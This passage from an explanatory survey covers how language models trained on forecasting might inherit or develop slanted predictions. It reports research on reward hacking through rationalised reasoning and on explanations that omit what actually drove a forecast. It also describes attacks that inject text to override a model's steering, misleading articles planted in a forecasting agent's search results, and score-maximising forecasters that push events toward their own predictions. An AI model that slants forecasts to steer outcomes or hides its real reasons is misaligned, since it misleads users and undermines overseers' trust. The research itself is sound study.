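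Experiments also show that outcome-trained models depend heavily on evidence. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained with rewards for accurate forecasts. The model was right at least 86% of the time when the news passages in its prompt mentioned the correct answer, and at most 33% of the time when they did not. This may be partly because events the press has already discussed are easier to predict.

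A model that reasons from evidence may still be imitating a careful forecaster's way of weighing it. Training with GRPO starts from answers the model already gives and makes the better-scoring ones more common. If those answers imitate different authors, training may mostly select among the authors.

The earlier example of a weighted mixture shows how such selection could work. Its four authors forecast the probability that inflation would exceed 5%, and their shares and forecasts are invented. Suppose the true probability is 15%, and training multiplies each author's share by e^(−kc), then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. Here c is how much the author's expected Brier score exceeds that of the best possible forecast, and k is the strength of the reward. This reweighting is the mathematically ideal result when training also penalises a model for moving away from its starting point.

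| Author | Forecast | Extra score (c) | Share before training | Share with k = 20 | Share with k = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pundit | 60% | 0.2025 | 50% | 3% | 0% |
| Official | 5% | 0.0100 | 20% | 50% | 21% |
| Interested analyst | 40% | 0.0625 | 20% | 17% | 0% |
| Scored forecaster | 15% | 0 | 10% | 30% | 79% |

A weak accuracy reward nearly stops the model from answering as the pundit but more than doubles how often it answers as the official, because the official's reassuring forecast is only ten percentage points too low. Even with a reward ten times as strong, the model answers as the official about a fifth of the time. On any single question, the official is also likely to score better than the forecaster who gave the right probability, because inflation stays at or below 5% in 85% of cases.

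Sarfati and colleagues provide some evidence that written reasoning changes a model's forecasts less than it appears to. They made a larger Eternis model answer without writing any reasoning. On 67% of the test questions, its answer matched the one it most often gave after reasoning. Its confidence was also nearly the same, and reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

This is weak evidence that training selects among existing answers, because the model had already read the news passages and could have weighed them internally before writing anything. The test also didn't cover agents, such as Preseen's, that use their reasoning to decide what to search for next.

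The simulator view may therefore explain where a model's possible answers come from better than it explains which answer the model gives after training. Nobody seems to have tested whether a model trained on outcomes still skews its forecasts differently when a prompt casts it as a governor rather than a short seller.

### What an accuracy reward can correct

An accuracy reward works against any slant that worsens the score on the training questions. A slant of ten percentage points worsens the Brier score by 0.01 on average, and a slant of two points worsens it by 0.0004. Luck can easily hide such small effects. If every event has a 30% chance of happening, it takes about 340 independent questions for a consistent ten-point slant to worsen a forecaster's average score by two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck. A two-point slant takes about 8,400. A small slant that appears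 only in forecasts about central banks could therefore remain after training on a few thousand questions on many topics.

The training algorithm can also distort probabilities. Ye and colleagues show that the standard version of GRPO, which divides rewards by how much they vary within a group of answers, may push a model away from the honest forecast. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and the rewards for the model's answers vary half as much when it happens as when it doesn't. Training then pushes the forecast towards 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3/2), or about 82%. Ye and colleagues avoid this by leaving out the division, as do Chandak and colleagues.

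### What the reward leaves alone

The usual reward depends on a forecast's probability and, for open-ended questions, on its short answer. An alarming explanation gets the same reward as a calm one if both lead to the same probability. Chandak and colleagues excluded long written forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them. They also excluded open-ended questions with numerical answers, such as next year's inflation rate.

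The model's choice of evidence affects its reward only if it changes the probability it forecasts. One example forecast from Afifi and colleagues' trained model shows how little the evidence may matter. The question, asked as of 11 June 2026, was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The model's searches returned old material about Trump's withdrawal from the nuclear deal in 2018 and an article from August 2024, and a filter blocked the pages it tried to read in full. In some of its notes, the model wrote as if the 2024 election were still to come. It forecast 20% and no meeting took place, so its Brier score was 0.04, which would have earned a reward of 0.96 out of 1 in training.

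Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that rewarding a single outcome can lead models to write reasoning that merely rationalises it. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, point out that models can earn rewards without learning to reason properly more easily in forecasting than in other kinds of training. Developers could instead have another model check the reasoning against a rubric, a list of criteria, and reward it accordingly. A rubric could penalise one-sided evidence, but it could also reward whatever its author finds persuasive. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) reviews several attempts to use rubrics and concludes that it remains unclear how to choose criteria for forecasting or assign credit across a long investigation.

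Training can't directly reward accuracy on questions that never resolve, such as what inflation would have been if the central bank had chosen a different interest rate. It might still help if a model answers these questions the way it answers ordinary ones, but Alexander reports that this worked poorly about a year ago, when models did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if some other event happens first. A slant could persist more easily in conditional forecasts, which policymakers often need most.

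Training also won't remove a slant in forecasts if the slant causes events to match them. Training on past events neither rewards nor penalises such influence, but some newer systems answer open questions and are rewarded once the outcomes are known. If people act on those answers before then, a forecast that brings about the predicted event earns a better score. Lee and colleagues list self-fulfilling predictions among the risks of AI forecasting. A later section examines how scoring rules work when forecasts affect events.

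### Stated forecasts and internal information

Sarfati and colleagues also investigated whether a model's internal state contains information missing from its forecast. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to estimate the probability that Eternis-Forecaster 8B's answer was right. When the model's stated confidence was about 93%, its answer was right 70% of the time. Across all its answers, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy averaged 9.3 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for the probe's estimates.

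The probe was no better than the stated confidence at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Its advantage was that its numbers matched the model's actual accuracy more closely, and adjusting the stated numbers to fit past accuracy might have achieved much the same. The result therefore doesn't show that the model privately held a more honest forecast. The probe on another model, GLM-4.5-Air, was also better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, which is stronger evidence that the stated forecast left out information.

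To test the written reasoning, Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article at a time from the Eternis model's prompt. In 460 cases, this changed the forecast by more than five percentage points. In 107 of these (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it normally would between two runs of the same prompt, so a reader would have had no sign that the missing article mattered. The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of those 107 cases.

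The influence of false evidence was more often visible in the model's reasoning. When Sarfati and colleagues added one misleading article to each prompt, the forecast followed the article on 81% of the questions with the reasoning mentioning it, and on 2.5% without the reasoning mentioning it. An author with a stake in the outcome could therefore influence such a forecaster by getting a persuasive article into its search results, even if training had removed every slant the model inherited.

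The differences that Sarfati and colleagues found don't amount to strategic forecasting, since overconfidence doesn't consistently favour a particular outcome and the probe measured the chance of being right, not the model's aims. Their results show that a model's explanation is an unreliable guide to what influenced its forecast, so a governor's motives could have affected the forecast even if the explanation doesn't mention them.

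### Training a model to predict its own forecasts

Accuracy rewards are hard to use for distant events because developers would have to wait years for the outcomes. In April 2026, *Recursive forecasting*, written by Arun on behalf of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a solution for models that pursue only the rewards they receive soon after answering. If graders usually reward such a model's long-term forecasts for looking good, it will write impressive forecasts instead of accurate ones.

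Arun's method divides a long forecast into a chain of shorter ones. For an election on 7 November, the developers proceed as follows:

1. On 7 August, they ask the model what it will predict on 7 September about its own October forecast.
2. On 7 September, they ask what it will forecast on 7 October. They use this answer to score the August one.
3. On 7 October, they ask who will win, and use this answer to score the September one.
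4. On 7 November, they score the October answer against the result.

The model receives the reward for each answer within a month. If the model predicts that it will correct a mistake later, that is a reason to correct it now, so its best strategy at every step is to predict the real result.

A bias inherited from the imitated author could grow from later forecasts to earlier ones before training corrects it. Suppose a candidate has a 60% chance of winning and no news changes this. A model imitating an optimistic supporter adds three points to its estimate of the right answer, so in October it forecasts 63%. In September, the right answer is its October forecast, so it adds three points to 63% and forecasts 66%. In August it forecasts 69%. This happens only if the model predicts that its later forecasts will lean the same way. Arun calculates that such a bias grows by a constant amount at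 each step under the Brier score but exponentially under the logarithmic score.

Training could also reverse the growth. Each forecast in the example is three points above the number that determines its reward, so every training step penalises the slant. Comparing a forecast with another probability may be less noisy than comparing it with a yes-or-no result, which could make a small slant easier to detect than in ordinary outcome training.

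But if the model adds its three points only in October, it will correctly predict 63% in August and September and earn full marks for both. Only the election result can then show that the October forecast was too high, but one election isn't enough to detect a three-point error. On a question that never resolves, a model imitating a governor could earn perfect scores by predicting what it would later say as the governor. Arun therefore thinks a reward based on the real outcome is essential.

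Arun has not reported testing the method, which was designed to counter a model's tendency to seek quick rewards, so its effect on an imitated motive is conjecture. The method also doesn't protect against forecasts that change events. In Arun's example, several AI companies ask a shared system whether their competitors will keep releasing models cautiously. The system predicts that most will speed up, each company speeds up to avoid falling behind, and the forecast earns a high score.

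## Labelling training text by its source

Rewards for accuracy change a model after it has learned from pundits, officials and analysts. Developers can also intervene during pre-training by putting a source label, such as a web domain, in front of each document. The model then learns how each source writes, and users can later request text like a particular source's by supplying its label.

### What a label adds to a name in a prompt

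A user can already write "from the national statistics office" at the top of a prompt, but newsletters and parodies in the training text sometimes contain the same phrase. Suppose the phrase appears on half of the office's own pages and in 1% of pundits' columns, and pundits write 25 times as many pages as the office. By the mixture formula described earlier, the probability that text with the phrase comes from the office is 0.5 / (0.5 + 25 × 0.01), or 67%, which leaves 33% for pundits. If developers correctly label every document with the domain it came from, no pundit's column carries the office's label, so the label raises the office's probability to 100%.

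Training also tests what the model takes a label to mean. Whenever the office's label appears in the training text, the document after it came from the office, and training corrects the model if it predicted something else. The model has had no such training on a phrase that a user makes up.

However, a label identifies only where a text was published, and the same place can publish people with different motives. A newspaper's domain covers its reporters, its columnists and the politicians they quote. A central bank's domain covers staff research as well as the governor's speeches, and a model that has learned this label well will also have learned any tendency of the bank to forecast inflation close to its target. Labels could therefore help users choose more reliably which author a model imitates, but the forecast is only as disinterested as the source they choose.

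### Training with web addresses

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested labels on ordinary web text. For the first 90% of training, they put the web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document. The model could read the label but was trained to predict only the document, because training it to predict the label too had slightly hurt performance in early trials. For the last 10%, they left the labels out so that the model would also work without them. A model trained with labels throughout averaged only 50.3% on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning when given no labels.

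The table shows average scores on the same ten tests for their main models, which had 1.6 billion parameters.

| Training | No label in the prompt | Label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.7% | 55.8% |
| With labels, then without | 56.7% | 57.2% |

Gao and colleagues made up a suitable web address for each test, such as www.factquizmaster.com for a quiz. These addresses barely helped the standard model and helped the label-trained model slightly more. The differences are small and each model comes from a single training run, though the researchers argue that repeated runs would vary little.

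Real addresses had larger effects when the prompt contained no worked examples. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, the label-trained model scored 54.7% without a label. It scored 53.6% with the address of 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for offensive posts, and 60.9% with www.factmonster.com, a trivia site. Most of the 7.3-point gap between the two sites came from the trivia site's address raising the score.

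The researchers also had the models write 4,096 short texts with and without the Wikipedia label, and used an automatic classifier to score them for toxicity. The label reduced toxicity even in the model trained without labels, and reduced it more in the model trained with them.

Toxicity and quiz accuracy are only proxies for steering. Toxic language is easy to see and a quiz has a known answer, but a steered inflation forecast can be polite and well informed while still being half a point too low. Nobody seems to have measured whether a source label changes which way a model's forecasts lean. *MAPLE* (2026) trains otherwise identical models on news articles with and without labels for the web address, country and continent, then tests them with and without labels in the prompt. Using this design with forecasts could help to answer the question, because it would separate the effect of training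 on labels from the effect of naming a source in the prompt.

Users would have to be careful with invented addresses. The quiz address was not real, so the model must have inferred its meaning from the words in it. An invented address containing "honest forecasts" might likewise lead the model to imitate the kind of site that uses such a name, which could be an investment newsletter. Labels don't need meaningful names to be useful in training. When Gao and colleagues replaced every domain with a random string, the model's average score without a label was still 56.7%, which suggests that labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source.

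### When labels hurt, and which ones help

Labels can also make a model worse at working out the source for itself. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) showed this with artificial languages. Each text was a string of symbols produced by rules at five levels. Each level had two possible sets of rules, which made 32 grammars. Half of the training texts carried a label naming the rules used at some or all of the levels. The researchers then gave the models the beginning of an unlabelled text and checked whether their completions were grammatical.

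| Levels named by the training label | After 5 symbols | After 10 symbols | After 25 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| 1 | 80% | 82% | 88% |
| 3 | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| 5 | 0% | 74% | 83% |

Higuchi and colleagues explain that to predict an unlabelled text, a model must infer which grammar produced it and then continue in that grammar. Labels make continuing easier to learn but give the model less practice at inferring the grammar. When models trained with three or five levels of labels had processed only five symbols, classifiers reading their internal states identified the grammar no better than chance. Longer texts contain more evidence of their grammar, so the weakness mostly disappears.

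If the same thing happens with real text, a label-trained model given a short question and no label would be worse than an ordinary model at inferring which forecaster to imitate. Many forecasting questions are a single sentence, so in that case users of such a model should always supply a label. This is an inference from results on strings of symbols, but an experiment with English web text found a milder version of the pattern.

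Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi trained models of 1.5 billion parameters for *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) and tested them without labels. The model trained with full web addresses averaged 46.9% on questions alone, against 46.7% for a standard model. With five worked examples before each question, it scored 47.8%, while the standard model still scored 46.7%. The addresses did no harm with short prompts but helped only with long ones. Fan and colleagues could not reproduce the gain that Gao and colleagues reported, possibly because they used different training text and test software.

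Fan and colleagues also tried labels for topic and format, and a score for educational quality. Neither sped up training, and adding the quality score to the web address removed the address's benefit. *Beyond URLs* (2025) later found that finely graded quality scores did speed up training, while coarse ones made no noticeable difference. It also found that combining two helpful labels gave no further benefit.

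A label that doesn't speed up training can still control what a model writes. Fan and colleagues compared a model's predictions with and without a label, then exaggerated the difference when generating text. When GPT-4o rated the texts, which were about health and history, topic and format labels did better than web addresses or quality scores. The method could also change the facts a model stated. With a label for a personal blog about fashion, one model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "of his taste in makeup".

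Exaggerating a label's effect would be a bad way to get a forecast. If a model gives a recession a 20% chance without a label and 40% with one, doubling the label's effect by this method gives 64%, which is neither the model's ordinary forecast nor the source's. Fan and colleagues warn that the exaggerated numbers are no longer faithful probabilities.

Developers have already used labels on a larger scale. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large open model whose training documents each began with a line that could give the content type, language, domain and source. At first the model had to predict both this line and the text, but at a later stage it had to predict only the text.

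Training a model to predict source labels could help people find out whom it is imitating. Hubinger and colleagues suggest inserting the labels at random points in training documents. Developers could then stop the model at any point in a text and have it predict the label. In a forecast, for example, they could check whether the most likely source changes from a statistics office to a tabloid after the model writes an alarming sentence. The predictions would show the weight of each labelled source in the mixture, but not the source's motives.

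### Labels that a model may doubt

Hubinger and colleagues wanted to label training text with its date and web address, partly so that a user could ask for a genuine document from the future. A label with next year's date and the statistics office's address should rule out a parody on some other website. But a label is only evidence, which someone could have faked or got wrong, and a model that allows for such errors may not fully rely on it.

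They therefore advise developers to keep every label in the training data as accurate as possible, and to make this commitment obvious to the model. They think users can still put false labels in prompts, because the model should have learned only how its training data came about. But a model that has learned to predict any text resembling its training data, wherever it appears, might also learn that people put false labels in prompts.

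Future dates pose a problem for this advice. Any document dated after the developers finished collecting the data is mislabelled, perhaps because software mistook the date of a planned event for the date of publication. A model could learn from a handful of such mistakes that a future date means a present-day page with the wrong label. This is an inference, and accurate labels on newer text added later might correct what the model learned.

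A model may also recognise the whole request as a prompt. If a document is improbable enough, the most likely explanation for its opening lines is that someone wrote them to get an answer from a language model. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the model might then continue the prompt instead of answering it. They think labels for date and origin would make this less likely but would not prevent it, since a model can learn that prompts sometimes contain invented labels.

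Labels that mark a text as unreliable may also fail to stop a model from believing it. *Believe It or Not* (2025) further trained models on made-up documents containing false facts. Some of the documents began with a warning that they were synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The models still came to treat the false facts as true, and the warnings reduced this only for egregious falsehoods. Telling the models to pretend that the facts were true largely prevented this. A warning about a pundit's poor record might similarly fail to stop a model from absorbing the pundit's predictions, although repeated training on one false claim is very different from pre-training on millions of conflicting documents.

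### A control channel that text cannot overwrite

The text that follows a label at the top of a prompt, including any articles that a forecasting agent reads, can weaken the label's effect. Castillo and colleagues designed their MANCELLE models to keep control information separate from such text.

The researchers divided the training documents into short segments, ran each one through a Google model, and recorded which of the model's features were active. Features are patterns of internal activity that tend to correspond to a recognisable subject or style. After discarding unclear features and merging similar ones, they had 844 units, each with a plain-language description.

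MANCELLE-3B, the larger of the two models, has two parts. An encoder receives a list of units that should be present in or absent from the next segment, and a decoder writes the text using the encoder's output. No information flows back to the encoder, so an alarming article in the prompt can't change the encoder's representation of the instructions. The researchers also spliced the training text to make earlier words less useful for predicting later ones, which forced the decoder to rely more on the encoder.

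To test the channel, Castillo and colleagues steered models towards various concepts, and an attacker added text to the prompt to try to remove those concepts from the answers. A language model scored how much of each concept remained. In the first attack, another language model wrote and revised the added text.

| Model and method of steering | Concept score kept |
|---|---|
| MANCELLE-3B, settings derived from examples | 92% |
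| MANCELLE-3B, settings derived from one sentence | 88% |
| Pythia-2.8B, trained to follow steering instructions in the prompt | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction in the prompt | 26% |
| SmolLM3-3B, instruction in the prompt | 19% |

The specially trained Pythia model followed the instructions more strongly than MANCELLE-3B before the attack and resisted it almost as well. But a stronger attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, removed 21 of 47 concepts from the Pythia model and only 2 of 37 from MANCELLE-3B with settings derived from examples. A smaller MANCELLE model also resisted attacks better than an ordinary model of about the same size trained on the same data, which suggests that the design itself improved resistance.

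The protection is incomplete. An attack that also altered some of MANCELLE-3B's internal values directly removed most of the steering. The text can also influence the control channel indirectly, because the model predicts the units for each new segment from what it has just written, and the researchers blend these predictions with the user's settings. They think exploiting this would probably require access to the model's internals. MANCELLE-3B is also weak by current standards. It scores 35% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while the older Qwen2.5-3B scores 57%.

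None of these tests involved forecasts. A concept can survive in a text while the probability changes, so a model set to write like a statistical report might keep its sober tone but still adopt an alarmed columnist's number. Blocking the articles' influence completely would also be undesirable, because some of them contain news that should change the forecast. A robust control channel could even make steering worse, because a company that set it to "reassuring" could slant every forecast, and users would find it hard to undo this with a prompt.

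### Recording a forecast as a claim

With source labels, the model's task is still to write what the source would write. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose changing that task in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their system, Scientist AI, would receive a statement such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" and estimate the probability that it is true.

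Software would first label direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements in the training data as facts. It would label almost everything else as communication acts, which record that a particular source said something at a particular time and place. *The Case for Scientist AI*, by LawZero, the research organisation behind the project, gives the example of a forecast that global temperatures will rise by at least 1.5°C by 2035. The data would record that a named source said this, leaving open whether it is true.

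A strategic forecast would be handled the same way. Suppose a governor says that inflation will be back at 2% by December. The training data would record that the governor said so at a press conference in March. A component called the Explainer would then propose reasons for the statement, which must always include the possibility that the claim is true. Another possible reason is that the governor wants firms to expect low inflation. In a talk on the project, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio stresses that people may write something for reasons other than its being true. Users could then ask whether inflation will be 2%, rather than what a governor would say about it.

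Bayes' rule shows how this would discount the governor's words. Suppose that inflation has a 30% chance of returning to 2% on the other evidence. Governors predict its return in 95% of the cases in which it does return, and in 80% of those in which it doesn't. The governor's statement then raises the probability only to

(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 34%

In an invented example, a statistician makes the same prediction as the governor, that inflation will return to 2%. If the statistician predicts this in 80% of the cases in which it happens and 20% of those in which it doesn't, the prediction would raise the probability of a return from 30% to 63%. An ordinary language model writing as the governor would probably just repeat that inflation will be 2%.

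The system would have to learn such discounts by comparing past statements with measured outcomes. That is feasible for inflation, which statisticians publish every month, but much harder for claims about what would have happened under a different interest rate. Someone who lies only occasionally, like the dishonest share tipster described earlier, would also be hard to discount, because their record looks much like an honest tipster's.

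Sorting mistakes could lead the system to treat a forecaster's slant as fact. For example, the software might find a central bank's projection for next year in a table of past inflation figures and enter it as a measurement. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for the sorting but have not completed an algorithm for it. They also assume that the system will explain what people say mainly by facts about the world, and that it will understand questions about facts even in fields where nearly all its data consists of claims. They say both assumptions need testing, and they report no experiments on forecasts.

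The proposal also addresses motives a forecaster might acquire from its own influence on events. Training would use a fixed set of data and would never reward the system for the effects of its published answers. A separate program would decide what to publish, using predictions of how publication would change the outcome to look for a self-consistent forecast. If there were several, as in the earlier bank run example, the program would choose between them by explicit criteria that people could audit. Publishing the lowest forecast to protect depositors would still steer events, but the preference behind that choice would be written into the program's rules, where outsiders could object to it.

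## Imitating forecasters whose predictions are scored

Labelling sources helps users only if some of those sources have little reason to steer events. Participants in forecasting tournaments may be such sources. Each of their forecasts includes a probability, a deadline and the criteria for deciding what happened, and the organisers later score it against the outcome. Developers could train a model on these forecasts or prompt it to imitate the people who made them. Researchers have already built much of what this would require, but their aim was to make models more accurate. Nobody appears to have measured whether such training or prompting also makes models steer events less.

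### Building a collection

*Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024) points out that people often word predictions vaguely, and that it can be hard to tell a real prediction from an offhand remark. Tournament organisers avoid both problems by writing the questions themselves. One example in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a question about whether SpaceX's Starship would lift off before 1 May 2023. A launch counted only if the rocket left the pad intact and under its own power by 11:59 pm Eastern time on 30 April.

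Halawi and colleagues gathered 48,754 questions and about 7.2 million forecasts from five platforms. They dropped questions that were badly defined or had attracted few forecasts or little trading, and kept 5,516 yes-or-no questions. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) uses a stricter rule, keeping only Metaculus questions with at least 100 forecasts. Questions can also come from official statistics. *ForecastBench* (2024), for example, includes questions about temperatures recorded at French weather stations.

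The dates of practice forecasts can reveal the answer. The Starship question resolved on 20 April, ten days before it was due to close. A question about whether something will happen by a deadline can resolve early only if the answer is yes, so spacing practice forecasts evenly up to the resolution date would reveal the outcome. Halawi and colleagues based their spacing on the planned closing date instead. Labels for track records could also reveal outcomes. A label that places a forecaster in the top 2% should count only questions that had resolved when that person made the forecast.

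Developers also have to decide whether to keep the comments in which forecasters explain their numbers. Comments could teach a model how accurate forecasters reason, but some include other people's writing. Zong and colleagues noticed that some forecasters pasted in text from Wikipedia or the *New York Times*, and removed comments that quoted heavily. Together with other filters, this cut their data from 426,909 forecasts to 55,099.

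*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to look for 60 patterns of reasoning in 55,463 comments from a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence agency between 2011 and 2015. Fewer than 1% of the comments showed a political preference, although other signs of bias were fairly common. This suggests tournament comments are much less partisan than newspaper columns. However, half of the tournament comments were 35 words or shorter, and GPT-4o could not have detected a motive the forecaster did not reveal.

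A score based on these patterns had a correlation of 0.51 with forecasters' accuracy over a season. It identified poor forecasters better than the best ones, and the previous year's accuracy predicted accuracy better than the comments did. Developers could therefore use comments to exclude weak forecasters and past results to label strong ones.

### What existing models learned to imitate

For *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), Zou, Xiao and colleagues collected 6,707 questions, daily crowd forecasts, and a dated news archive. They trained a small model to predict the average of the day's crowd forecast and the eventual outcome. If the crowd said 70% and the event happened, the target was 85%. Halawi and colleagues had a language model write many forecasts with its reasoning, then trained another model on the ones that had beaten the crowd, rather than on human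 comments.

Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained small models to match market prices on the 512 busiest yes-or-no questions on Polymarket. One model with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to the prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model. Since Levy measured closeness to the market, this shows that the model learned to imitate traders, but not that it predicted events better.

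Levy preferred prices because a single outcome is a noisy measure of a probability. To test this, Levy trained a model on arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75, but graded it against a random draw of 0 or 100, using the true answer as the percentage chance of drawing 100. The results were closer to those of a model graded on the true answers in one run, and closer to those of a model rewarded only for formatting its answers properly in another.

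Prices avoid that noise, but a model rewarded for matching them will also learn any bias they contain. Lee and colleagues point out that training only on market forecasts makes it hard to outperform the market, and recommend using outcomes as well. Datasets for this exist, including the one in *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026), which pairs each market's trading history with its final result.

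### Incentives in tournaments and markets

Forecasters whose predictions are scored probably try to influence events less than pundits or governors do. Clear scoring criteria exclude claims too vague to be wrong, slanting a forecast lowers the forecaster's score, and most tournament players have no audience to influence. The benefit of clear criteria is the most certain, but they apply only to the number, not to an alarming comment underneath it.

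Points are less reliable at discouraging slanted forecasts, because many players want to win rather than to score well on average. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021), Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues give the example of two players who forecast the same event, with a prize for the better score. The first believes the event has an 80% chance of happening, and the second believes 90%. If both report honestly, the first player wins only if the event does not happen, which that player thinks has a 20% chance. By reporting 95% instead, the first player would win if the event happens, which they consider 80% likely.

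This also happens in real contests. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 competition to predict American college basketball results by modelling the other entries as well as the games, then searching for the submission most likely to finish in the top five. Strong forecasters may have the opposite incentive. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) shows that those who expect to finish far ahead can improve their chance of winning by making their forecasts less extreme.

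Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest can always make honesty the single best strategy only if it chooses the winner partly by chance. They propose a lottery in which a better score gives a player a better chance of the prize. A model trained on entries from a tournament without such a lottery could become too bold or too cautious. But these distortions don't favour any particular outcome. The player in the example would understate a 20% chance just as readily as overstate an 80% chance.

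Market traders are more of a concern because some of them want to change the price. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reports that politicians have often bet on themselves to make their victory look more likely. To test whether such bets work, Rasooly and Rozzi made random bets in 817 markets on the site Manifold, each moving the price up or down by five percentage points, and left some markets alone for comparison. Other traders reversed part of the change, mostly in the first week, but an effect was still visible after 60 days.

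Markets were harder to manipulate when they had more traders or when another platform had a market on the same question. Manifold mostly used play money, but a smaller experiment with a currency that users could exchange for dollars gave broadly similar results. Levy's choice of the busiest markets should therefore provide some protection against manipulation. However, these are also the markets that journalists and voters watch, so a manipulator has more to gain from moving them.

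### When the model has a larger audience

An unknown player in a forecasting tournament can predict a bank run without frightening anyone. If a popular chatbot learns to imitate that player and gives the same forecast to millions of depositors, some of them may withdraw their money, an effect the player had no reason to consider.

The player's record doesn't show how accurate the forecast will be with this larger audience. In the earlier example of a city where people take more care when they expect more infections, a private forecast of 2,000 infections a day is correct. If a chatbot tells the whole city, the number falls to 1,000. Even a model that perfectly imitated an honest and accurate forecaster would predict twice the actual number.

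### What scoring rules reward when forecasts affect events

Oesterheld and colleagues examine what happens when a forecaster who cares only about its score can influence the event. In their simplest case, the true probability after publication is

f = s + a(p − s)

where p is the published forecast, s is the self-consistent one, and a is the forecaster's influence. If a is 0.25, raising the forecast by four points raises the true probability by one.

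The expected Brier score is f(1 − p)² + (1 − f)p², and lower is better. Setting its slope to zero gives

p − f = a(p − 0.5)

so the forecaster does best with an error that grows with its influence and with the forecast's distance from 50%. The table applies this to an event with a self-consistent forecast of 60%. In the last row, no forecast satisfies the formula. The expected score keeps improving as the forecast rises, so the forecaster publishes 100%.

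| Influence (a) | Best-scoring forecast | Resulting probability | Error (points) | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.240 |
| 0.25 | 65% | 61.25% | 3.75 | 0.239 |
| 0.3 | 67.5% | 62.25% | 5.25 | 0.238 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 68% | 12 | 0.232 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 80% | 20 | 0.200 |

An honest forecast of 60% scores 0.240 in every row. As with the earlier forecaster whom depositors trusted completely, the gain comes from making the event more certain. If the self-consistent forecast were 40%, the forecaster would push the probability down instead. When the forecaster has little influence, the gain is tiny (about 0.001 at an influence of 0.25), and noisy training on outcomes might hardly reward it.

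Oesterheld and colleagues also prove limits on the error. For a yes-or-no question scored with the Brier score, the error is at most a times the forecast's distance from 50%, where a is now the most that the true probability can move for each point of change in the forecast. For other smooth scoring rules, the limit depends on the curve that shows an honest forecaster's expected score at each probability. It equals a times the curve's steepness, divided by its curvature.

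A scoring rule designed around this limit can make the error on a yes-or-no question as small as desired, but only by rewarding accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. With an influence of 0.4 and a permitted error of about 0.7 points, one such rule would penalise a small mistake about 110 times as heavily near 67% as near 50%. A model trained with it might learn very little about events with an even chance. For questions with three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

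To estimate how large the errors might be, they simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, using a scoring rule equivalent to the Brier score. They measured error as the square root of the summed squared errors in the five probabilities. The best-scoring forecast had an average error of 0.100, about the same as being seven percentage points too high on one outcome and seven too low on another. Its average distance from the self-consistent forecast was 0.152. These figures are for an ideal score-maximiser in an invented world and don't measure how often real models behave this way.

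Developers can avoid the problem with a different kind of training, which treats the outcome of the last forecast as fixed and moves the next forecast towards it, without rewarding the model for the effect of that move. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, repeating this leads to a self-consistent forecast. They also find that markets come close to a self-consistent forecast if every trader is small.

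When there are several self-consistent forecasts, however, the starting point determines which one the model reaches. In their example of a bank run, those forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the formula, publishing 65% makes the true probability about 66%, and repeated honest corrections raise the forecast to 90%. Starting from 55%, they lower it to 10%. If a model started near 60%, a slant of a few points learned from a short seller or a bank official could decide whether a run became likely, even if every later correction was honest.

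### Forecasting each policy separately

In the earlier Covid-19 example, any single forecast was wrong because officials responded to it. Boeken and colleagues propose making a separate forecast for each policy. This works because the forecasts can change which policy the officials choose but not what happens under each policy.

This requires the forecast to affect infections only through the policy. If the forecast frightens people into staying at home before the officials decide, it also affects infections directly. There must also be no hidden cause of both the policy and the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that if only the pattern of causes is known, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the policy separates the forecast from the outcome in this way.

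Hidden causes also make conditional forecasts easy to misread. Alexander gives the example of asking whether the economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election. The answer may be yes because a bad economy helped them win, not because their policies caused it. Similarly, inflation may be higher in years when a central bank raises interest rates, because the bank is responding to inflation.

One remedy is to forecast many combinations of circumstances, so that the cases being compared differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people to forecast but feasible for a model. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to test whether models can distinguish causes from associations. Researchers can reload a saved position in the game, change one thing and see what happens.

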